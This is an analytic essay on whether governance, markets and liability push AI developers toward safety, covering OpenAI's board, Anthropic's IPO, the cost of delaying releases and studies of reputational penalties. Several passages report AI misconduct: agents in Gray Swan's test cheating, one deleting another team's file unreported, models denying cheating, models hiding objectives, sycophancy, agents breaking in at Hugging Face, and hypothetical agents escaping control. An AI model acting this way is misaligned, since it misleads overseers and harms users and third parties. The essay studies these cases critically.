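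The people involved gave different reasons for the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and misled the board about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it. He later testified that he had written the board a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal.

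These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them.

Altman's dismissal was an imperfect test of whether OpenAI's board could stop a release, because the board wasn't trying to stop one. It had full legal authority to dismiss him, but OpenAI was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The directors also explained their decision badly, which left employees to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. A board that could show employees a failed safety test might get more support.

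In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A committee of the Foundation can stop a release. But almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company at the start, and no legal structure can prevent the staff from leaving.

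### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that American companies must publish before a share sale, on October 26, 2026. When it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) on November 17, it still planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million.

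The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in total for $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven partners and suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. The share price rose 17% on the first day of trading, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

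The buyers got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
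| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |

Even if every public investor wanted a model released, they couldn't outvote the founders or replace the Trust's directors. Nvidia and the other suppliers have good reason to want faster growth, but the shares they bought in the private sale carry no ordinary votes. So Anthropic's structure protects a delay from a shareholder revolt, provided the people in control want the delay.

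### Who could insist on a delay?

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, if directors are informed and have no personal stake, their decision on that balance stands unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over the balance if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, but members of the public can't. The duty therefore protects a board that chooses to delay a release, but will rarely force a board to delay one.

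The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power because it can replace directors. When the former central banker Ben Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) said that its trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic". The strongest part of the company's case is that trustees can therefore vote for a costly delay without losing money if the share price falls.

Critics doubt that the Trust would use this power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The membership supports his description. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists three trustees besides Bernanke: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and Stubbs. A fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who might later want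 a job at the company aren't wholly independent of its managers, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient.

The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-person board. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken any tie between the Trust's directors and the other three.

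Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees might favor caution, since many joined Anthropic because of its safety commitments. But they also own shares, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly employees can defeat a board. Rijo notes that Anthropic employees who leave for a competitor lose their special voting shares, which at least stops rivals' staff from voting them.

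Outside investors who thought Anthropic was ignoring the Trust would have trouble doing anything about it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep holding them throughout the lawsuit. At the first day's closing price, that stake would probably have cost more than $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement separately, but a public investor might want to sue because none of them had.

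Most releases don't need the Trust's approval. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers create regardless. This extra check is sensible because the argument is so convenient for the company. But if managers conclude that a model is safe enough, the policy lets them proceed on their own judgment.

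### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe the risks of buying its shares, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it listed. Many of the warnings concern safety. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that the company's safeguards "are incomplete". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and safety research. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they are safe.

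These warnings are weaker evidence of caution than they seem, because lawyers write them partly so that investors can't sue later by claiming they weren't told. The warnings may still make a delay easier. Anthropic told investors that its assessments could lead it to delay a model, restrict it or keep it from general use, so someone who bought shares after reading that has little ground to complain if it happens.

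Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. The filing's wording gives him some support because, as he points out, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The filing acknowledges that people inside and outside the company have raised the concern, but its language sounds mild given that Amodei, as Nolan reports, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote far less about the risks to everyone else and argues for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

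Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. The Trust adds a commentary, but the assessment is still Anthropic's own.

Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and he reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Investors therefore bought into a company that had reserved the right to delay a release but had told them it had to keep up with its rivals.

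### The cost of a 90-day delay

Sharma, who serves on an international AI standards committee, suggests that boards ask their finance chief to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Suppose the company holds back a new model for 90 days, starting from its position in the third quarter of 2026, and keeps selling the old ones.

| | Filed figure | During the delay |
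|---|---|---|
| Contract payments, mostly for computing | $69.8 billion in 12 months, or about $17 billion in 90 days | Mostly continue |
| Computing bought at short notice | $5.0 billion in the quarter | Anthropic could let some of it lapse |
| Staff | $3.15 billion in six months, or about $1.6 billion a quarter | Continues |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion in six months, or about $1.6 billion a quarter | Partly continues |
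| Revenue from existing models | $17.0 billion in the quarter | Continues unless customers leave |

The yearly contract payments come from an investor's note, AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), and the figure for short-notice computing comes from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because some contract payments are for computing that also appears in running costs.

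Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third. If it would have grown by the same amount again, and half of that growth depended on the new model, the delay would reduce the quarter's revenue by $2.7 billion. Some of that revenue would only be postponed. A bank that planned to have the new model rewrite its old software in January may wait until April and pay then. If the bank uses a rival's model instead, Anthropic loses that revenue. If it then moves all its other work to the rival, Anthropic keeps losing revenue long after the delay ends. Losing customers who supply 5% of revenue would cost about $3.4 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, more than the $2.7 billion from the delay.

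Anthropic could easily cover the missing $2.7 billion. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales brought in nearly $118 billion more before fees, so the shortfall is about 1% of the total. Even if it switched off every model for 90 days, it would lose only $17 billion of revenue, though the customers who relied on those models might never return.

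If news of the delay lowered the share price by 5%, shareholders would lose nearly $88 billion on paper, more than 30 times the missing revenue. A drop that large might be justified if they thought Anthropic was losing its lead. Much of the pressure on a rich company would therefore come from what a delay implied about its future, and from employees and founders who own shares, rather than from unpaid bills.

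Some of Anthropic's financing makes a short delay easier. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash for up to $42 billion of rent. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt. If Anthropic had used the full amount, 90 days of interest would add over $900 million to what it owed, but the company wouldn't have to pay that interest during the delay.

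Delaying a release will become more expensive for Anthropic. AdValorem reports that the company expects to incur nearly half of its $895.4 billion in commitments by the end of 2030. After the first year's $69.8 billion, that leaves almost $30 billion a quarter through 2030. About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or in contracts that can still be terminated, so the company has some room to cut back. The larger bills won't matter much if revenue keeps growing, but if it stalls, Anthropic will be least able to afford a delay when its managers most want a new product. A developer with the same kind of contracts and less cash could be in that position much sooner.

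### When everyone's savings depend on AI

A long pause at Anthropic would also affect its suppliers. Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, and Google also owns shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped growing, Google could lose both expected sales and part of the value of its investment. People who have never bought shares in either company might be affected through their pensions.

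Technology companies make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, so a 30% fall in their shares would cost a pension fund that tracked the index almost 15%, even if all other shares held steady. Not all of that value depends on AI, since Apple also sells phones and Microsoft sells spreadsheets. But such a fall would probably lower other share prices too, because households would feel poorer and spend less.

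Investment in AI also supports economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. AI's net contribution was smaller, because America imports much of the equipment, and buying less of it would also have reduced imports. Furman also noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices might have been lower, which would have helped other businesses grow. By 2026 the boom relied more on debt, so a sudden stop could hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

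All this gives governments a reason to hesitate. A finance minister who ordered a long pause could expect angry savers and lower tax revenue within weeks, while the disaster it prevented would never appear in any statistics. Still, governments have accepted losses like these before. In early 2020 they closed much of the world economy because of Covid-19, even as American shares fell by about a third. That November, China's government stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. But Covid was already killing people, and China's leaders don't face voters. A democracy that had to act on a forecast would find it harder. The US treasury secretary cited China rather than the stock market as his reason for rejecting a pause in September 2026.

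Anthropic's share price offers some evidence about how investors react to calls for slower AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed laws to enforce it in November, but investors still paid more for the shares than the company had first asked. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's legal duty to the public might lead investors to pay less.

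Anthropic's share price fell below $83 within a week of the listing, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). On November 30 Anthropic announced its six-week delay. By December 4 the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Other news also moved the price, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay, but investors plainly didn't treat the delay as a disaster. They may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or hoped that any longer slowdown would also apply to Anthropic's rivals and leave Anthropic in the lead.

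## When customers and investors reward safety

People who expect markets to favour safety argue that disasters are bad for business. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its customers' accounts if the agent sometimes ignores instructions. A developer with a reputation for safe products can charge more, sell to cautious industries such as medicine, and hire people who would refuse to work for a reckless company. Its shareholders have a claim on profits many years away, so a scandal could cost them far more than they would gain from launching a few weeks early. Investors who kept Anthropic's shares through its six-week delay may have seen caution as part of what they were paying for. If this argument is right, a company that ignores danger is making a business mistake, and it may lose business to competitors before a regulator could penalise it.

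In *How profits can drive AI safety*, the venture investor Geoff Ralston uses examples from history to argue that markets can reward safety. An estimated five billion passengers a year board planes without worrying, because decades of work made flying safe. Cybersecurity, which makes it possible for businesses to sell things online, is now a $300 billion industry. Ralston's fund backs companies that make AI safety tools, so he has a financial interest in the argument. Airlines also had strict regulators throughout, which makes it hard to say how safe flying would have become without them. Ralston himself thinks the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned AI, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

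### Why cheating once may not pay

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out the logic in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They imagined a firm whose customers can judge a product only after buying it. The firm can save money by secretly making the product worse, but its customers then find out and never come back. It keeps quality high if

*π*/*r* > *s*,

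where *π* is the yearly profit from honest work, *r* is the yearly interest rate and *s* is the amount the firm saves by cheating once. Dividing *π* by *r* gives the value today of all the profits the firm would lose.

Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 10%. Its future profits are worth $100 million today. If skipping its safety tests would save $30 million, it does the tests.

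The result depends on customers noticing. If they had a one in four chance of finding out, the developer's expected loss would be $25 million, and it would skip the tests. It would also skip them if it expected to leave the market in two years, since two years of profit are worth only about $17 million today.

Klein and Leffler concluded that a firm that earns nothing beyond its costs has nothing to lose by cheating, so customers who want quality have to pay a premium for it. A price war between AI developers could therefore make their products less safe, even if the developers weren't racing to release them.

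Frontier developers seem to have a lot to lose from a scandal. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and almost all of that value came from the future profits investors expected. If a scandal permanently destroyed a tenth of it, shareholders would lose about $175 billion, enough to fund a lot of testing.

But a developer in a race can also lose future profits by waiting. Suppose those profits are worth $1 trillion. A hasty release carries a 2% chance of a scandal that destroys half of them, for an expected loss of $10 billion. Waiting three months carries a 5% chance that a rival takes a lead that costs the developer the same $500 billion, for an expected loss of $25 billion. The developer does better by hurrying, and this would still be true if its future profits were worth $2 trillion, because both expected losses would double. The prospect of large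 future profits makes a developer careful only if it is more likely to lose them by rushing than by waiting.

### What share prices show about older industries

Economists can estimate what a failure costs a company by watching its share price. Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits to a serious failure, and its shares fall 3% on a day when the market falls 1%. The extra 2%, or $200 million, is roughly what investors think the failure will cost. If fines, damages and repairs account for $20 million of that, the other $180 million is called a reputational penalty. Most of it comes from investors expecting customers to leave or pay less.

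Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used this method to study car and drug recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). Shareholders lost much more than the cost of repairing or destroying the faulty products. Competitors' shares also fell, perhaps because buyers became suspicious of the whole industry.

The result for cars has not held up well. In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls, corrected problems in the data and found little evidence that shareholders lost much. Carmakers recall vehicles constantly, often for minor faults, so investors may not care about most recalls. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly did not re-examine the drug recalls.

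Air crashes allow a cleaner comparison because only some are the airline's fault. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell by about 2% on average after a crash caused by pilot error. They found no significant fall when the airline wasn't to blame, even though it had also lost a plane and its passengers. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the fall after pilot-error crashes. Lost customers are the most likely explanation for the rest.

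Unlike an airline's passengers, people who live downstream of a chemical plant usually aren't its customers. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell, but only by about as much as the law required them to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs. Investors apparently expected customers to keep buying from the polluters.

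John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found both patterns within the British financial industry in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). Regulators kept each misconduct case quiet until they imposed a penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the size of the fine. But it fell on firms that had wronged their customers or investors. The researchers detected no reputational loss at firms whose misconduct had harmed third parties.

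The studies support the pattern fairly well, with car recalls as the main exception. Customers punish a firm when its failure changes what they expect to get for their own money. Drivers have less reason to punish a polluting refinery that sells cheap petrol, because the petrol they get is still good.

Even the penalties for harming customers may not change what managers do. All of these studies begin with a failure that became public. If a $10 billion company would lose 2% of its value after exposure, but the chance of exposure is only one in ten, its expected loss is $20 million. A manager would still take that risk to save $30 million. Managers can also misjudge the chance of failure, as Boeing's apparently did with the 737 MAX.

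### Businesses that buy AI

Many of an AI developer's customers are businesses with customers of their own, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, which compete partly by making their chatbots safer. As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, the amount they do, divided by the amount that would maximise their joint profit, is

((2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*))^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Here *m* is the number of agencies and *β* is how quickly more safety data helps. *γ* measures how similar the agencies' products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four agencies, a *γ* of 0.8 and a *β* of 1, the formula gives the square root of 3, so each agency collects about 1.7 times as much safety data as would be best for the agencies as a group. Each is trying to win travellers from the other three, but when all four make their chatbots safer, the competitive advantages largely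 cancel out. The agencies would rather all spend less, but travellers get better chatbots.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily strengthen this effect. In the same example, going from two agencies to four lowers each agency's investment by about 15%, because each one sells less and has less profit to protect, as Klein and Leffler would have expected.

The developer that supplies the AI has a weaker incentive to invest in safety than the agencies do, because its safety work helps all of them but it must bargain with each for a share of the benefit. If it gets half the benefit, and the effectiveness of its data grows with the square root of the amount, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximize everyone's joint profit. The agencies make up the difference with their own data, so travellers are just as safe, but at a higher cost. This result optimistically assumes that small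 businesses can retrain a frontier model, which few real travel agencies could do.

The model leaves out catastrophes, and it also assumes that accidents cost the agencies money. The share-price studies suggest that they will do so mainly when the victims are the agencies' own travellers.

### How investors respond to AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined how share prices responded to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value on average. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures had larger effects than earlier ones. Inaccuracy hurt share prices most, followed by safety failures, then privacy breaches, then unfairness.

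That order loosely fits the older pattern. An inaccurate system fails the paying customer, while an unfair one often harms someone the customer is judging, such as a job applicant. Privacy fits less well because the leaked data often belongs to customers. The falls also reflect any fines and compensation investors expected, so they aren't purely reputational penalties.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, relative to how the shares would normally have moved. But this average covers only five American firms, so one large loss could account for most of it. For example, four losses of 5% and one of 85% would average 21%. Other financial firms' shares fell by just 0.13% over three days.

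*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) that share prices move less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. The disclosure may have lowered the share price in advance, in which case investors had already punished the company for the risk. It might also have protected the company from angry shareholders without making anyone safer.

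Some evidence suggests that investors value companies lower in advance for AI risk. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied how American shares performed in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They sorted companies by their existing ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance records. Shares in the fifth of companies with the lowest scores did 2.9% worse than expected, while those in the top fifth did about 1% better. The gap was wider among companies with more exposure to AI, and the scores that mattered most were for social issues, especially data privacy and security.

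Ceccarelli and Wang found that analysts didn't lower their profit forecasts for the low-scoring companies compared with the others, but insurance against a large fall in those companies' shares became relatively more expensive. Investors seemed to want a higher return for bearing the risk of a disaster. Even a small increase in the return they want can noticeably reduce a company's value. A company that will earn $100 million a year forever is worth $1.25 billion if investors want an 8% return, but only about $1.18 billion if they want 8.5%.

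The same study shows why some investors might want to own a careless company. In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bet on low-scoring companies with high AI exposure, and against high-scoring ones, gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang read this as payment for the risk of a disaster. A simpler reading is that these companies did well and the disasters didn't happen. Either way, investors who expected such returns had little reason to demand more caution. The study left out technology firms, so it concerns companies that use AI rather than those that build it.

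*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 into news about privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. It then tests whether companies that were more exposed to each kind of news earned different returns. The results varied by category. Misinformation news was closely related to governance and regulation, and more of it tended to mean that government policy was becoming clearer. Share prices that react to such news may therefore reflect expected government action more than the harm itself.

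Investors may want each company to be careful and still dislike a slower industry. On September 14, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 147 points after AI executives called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The drop was less than 1%, and other news may have contributed.

### The harms that companies leave out of their filings

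Listed American companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company can therefore leave out a harm to other people if it doesn't expect the harm to cost it much. Allmendinger and colleagues used this rule to test which AI harms companies treat as risks to their own business.

Researchers collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that general kind of risk in the filings in force beforehand or in its next one. In 950 of these cases, almost exactly half, the company had not disclosed it in either.

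In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the kind of risk in the first incident but not the second.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which AI made errors, broke down or came under attack, but only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation, damage to news media and the concentration of power. Companies' earlier filings covered 1% of social harms, compared with the roughly 29% they would have covered if companies had disclosed the same number of risks without regard to which ones actually caused them trouble.

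Disclosure has improved a great deal for some harms and hardly at all for others:

| Kind of harm | Share never disclosed, earlier | Share never disclosed, recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean groups of people | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

The middle row supports the view that pressure can make companies pay attention to outsiders, but it doesn't show that the pressure came from customers or investors. Companies began disclosing many kinds of AI risk around the same time, after ChatGPT's release, and European rules on online platforms and AI arrived in the same period.

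Large companies also have less reason to mention any single harm. Amazon had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, although some of them injured its workers. For a company of Amazon's size, a warehouse accident may be too small to interest investors. This is the reverse of the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm is too small to pay for a large disaster.

Companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. When criminals run fake celebrity advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose their savings, but American law largely protects the platform from claims over what other people post.

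A company that doesn't disclose a harm may still have paid for it. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, and some companies may have left out risks they should have mentioned. The researchers also matched generously, counting a vague sentence about the right kind of risk as disclosure. They could study only companies that file with the American regulator. OpenAI doesn't, and it was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

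### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

The market appears to have punished Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), for an unsafe AI product. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, partly because, officials said, the company had not shown them the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's fines over the accident and how the company reported it came to about $2 million.

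GM lost far more than the fines, but it's difficult to say how much of the loss was a reputational penalty. The injured woman was a pedestrian, not a passenger, and the state took the cars off the road. When GM gave up on robotaxis a year later, it blamed growing competition and the time and money they would need. The business was costing GM over $1 billion a year, so the only profits it gave up were ones it hoped to make in the future.

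One of those competitors was Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which continued to operate in San Francisco and expanded to other cities. This is some evidence that a safer company wins in the end. But Waymo benefited from a permit system that could remove its less careful rival, and AI chatbots don't need such permits.

### Do obedient models sell better?

An AI model that does what people ask is usually both safer and more useful, so developers may not have to choose between safety and sales. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has given developers strong reasons to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model behaves as its makers intend. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations with a model to try to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. Another model then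 scores the results.

Misbehaviour on this test fell substantially during 2025. Rinehart says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved, but calls xAI "a different story altogether". He quotes Jan Leike, who left OpenAI over its treatment of safety and now leads alignment work at Anthropic. Leike was pleased to have a measure that engineers could steadily improve, but wrote that alignment was not solved. Rinehart accepts that progress may not continue as models become more capable.

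Rinehart doesn't explain why competition would have this effect. The obvious reason is that customers don't want to pay for an agent that does something other than what they asked. This probably accounts for much of the improvement, since a coding agent that deletes the wrong files is a bad product. But developers also had other reasons to work on alignment, including their own fear of what misaligned AI might do. And xAI faced the same competition without getting the same result, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

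Obedience can also make a model more dangerous to people who aren't giving the instructions. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of real people into sexualised pictures at users' request. xAI restricted the feature after governments threatened action and began investigations.

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is a harder case for Rinehart's argument, because the customers themselves were at risk. OpenAI withdrew it after they complained, but had released it partly because customers liked it in the trial. The flattery they complained about was also so crude that people shared examples as jokes. More skilful flattery might have kept them happy for much longer.

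When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. These users liked its warmth and writing as well as its agreeableness, so they weren't simply asking for flattery. But OpenAI still had a commercial reason to keep selling a model with a known fault, and it didn't finally retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

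After the Pentagon dispute, customers also seemed to reward Anthropic for a principle that didn't affect their own use of its chatbot, though downloading a free app is an easy way to show support.

### Can buyers tell which models are safe?

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when they can't. Suppose a safe AI model costs $90 per customer to provide and is worth $100 to a customer, while an unsafe one costs $50 and is worth $60. Customers who could tell the two apart would buy the safe one for $95. If they can't, and they think half of all models are safe, they will pay at most $80. The safe model's developer would lose at least $10 on every sale, so it either leaves the market or stops paying for safety.

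Buyers have had little independent information about AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public data on safety comes from the developers' own tests. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

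Independent testing is the natural remedy, and the security company Gray Swan began to publish its own results on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 tests, including one of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 settings. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

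| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places among the 20 tested. We would expect this from Rinehart's argument if customers were pushing the leading developers towards honest agents. But Google is also a leading developer, and it was selling one model that cheated nearly eight times as often as another, even though it had the same reputation to protect with both.

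A careful business could have found some of these differences itself. If it thoroughly checked 100 tasks, and its tasks led agents to cheat as often as Gray Swan's do, it would have about a 98% chance of catching Claude Fable 5.2 cheating at least once and a 55% chance of catching GPT-6.2 Astra. It would probably catch Gemini 3.8 Flash dozens of times. Many businesses don't check that thoroughly, because they use agents to save work. When an agent cheats well, the result also looks like a finished job.

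Testing is unlikely to reveal the rarest failures. If a model did something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a buyer who checked 100 of them would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. Gray Swan could run far more tests than one buyer and still miss it. Buyers would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a model's safeguards resist attack, and trust that it is relevant to failures nobody has seen. The tracker measures safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but a business choosing a model to answer its email has no selfish reason to look at those results, because the victims would mostly be strangers.

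The cheating results should matter more to a business, because it receives the botched work. Gray Swan has therefore set up a fairly good test of whether customers reward safety when they can see it. If they do, Google should either lose customers to less dishonest models or quickly bring down the 62.8% figure. By December 5, the figures had been public for only four days, too short for either to show.

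## Liability, insurance and rules that bind every firm

Customers rarely punish a company for harming strangers, but a court can make the company compensate the people it harmed. A developer will delay a release if it expects to pay more in damages than it would earn by releasing early. This doesn't require an official to understand the system or approve it first.

### Courts or inspectors

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks of their own products, because each company can then choose the precautions that suit it. It is also cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after someone gets hurt, while inspectors have to visit safe firms too. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might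 cause, or would probably never be sued. Shavell thought a mixture of the two was often best.

An AI developer can run any test it likes on its own model, while officials mostly see the results it shares. This is a reason to rely on liability. But a developer can also be slow to learn what its systems are doing. OpenAI didn't notice its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until well after others had contained the threat, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

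Many victims of AI will never sue. Suppose a chatbot's bad financial advice costs a million people $50 each. The harm totals $50 million, but almost nobody would hire a lawyer over $50. Other victims can't tell which company's model hurt them, and some don't find out until years later. If three quarters of the harm never leads to a claim, the developer has only a quarter of the incentive it should have to prevent that harm.

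People harmed by AI might sometimes have no obvious defendant to sue. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Anyone harmed by such agents could recover money only if the law held the original developer responsible.

### The harm that no court could recover

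The company in the earlier $10 billion example, which was worth $500 billion and had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. A court could order it to pay the full $5 trillion but could collect at most $500 billion, so the victims would bear the other 90% of the loss.

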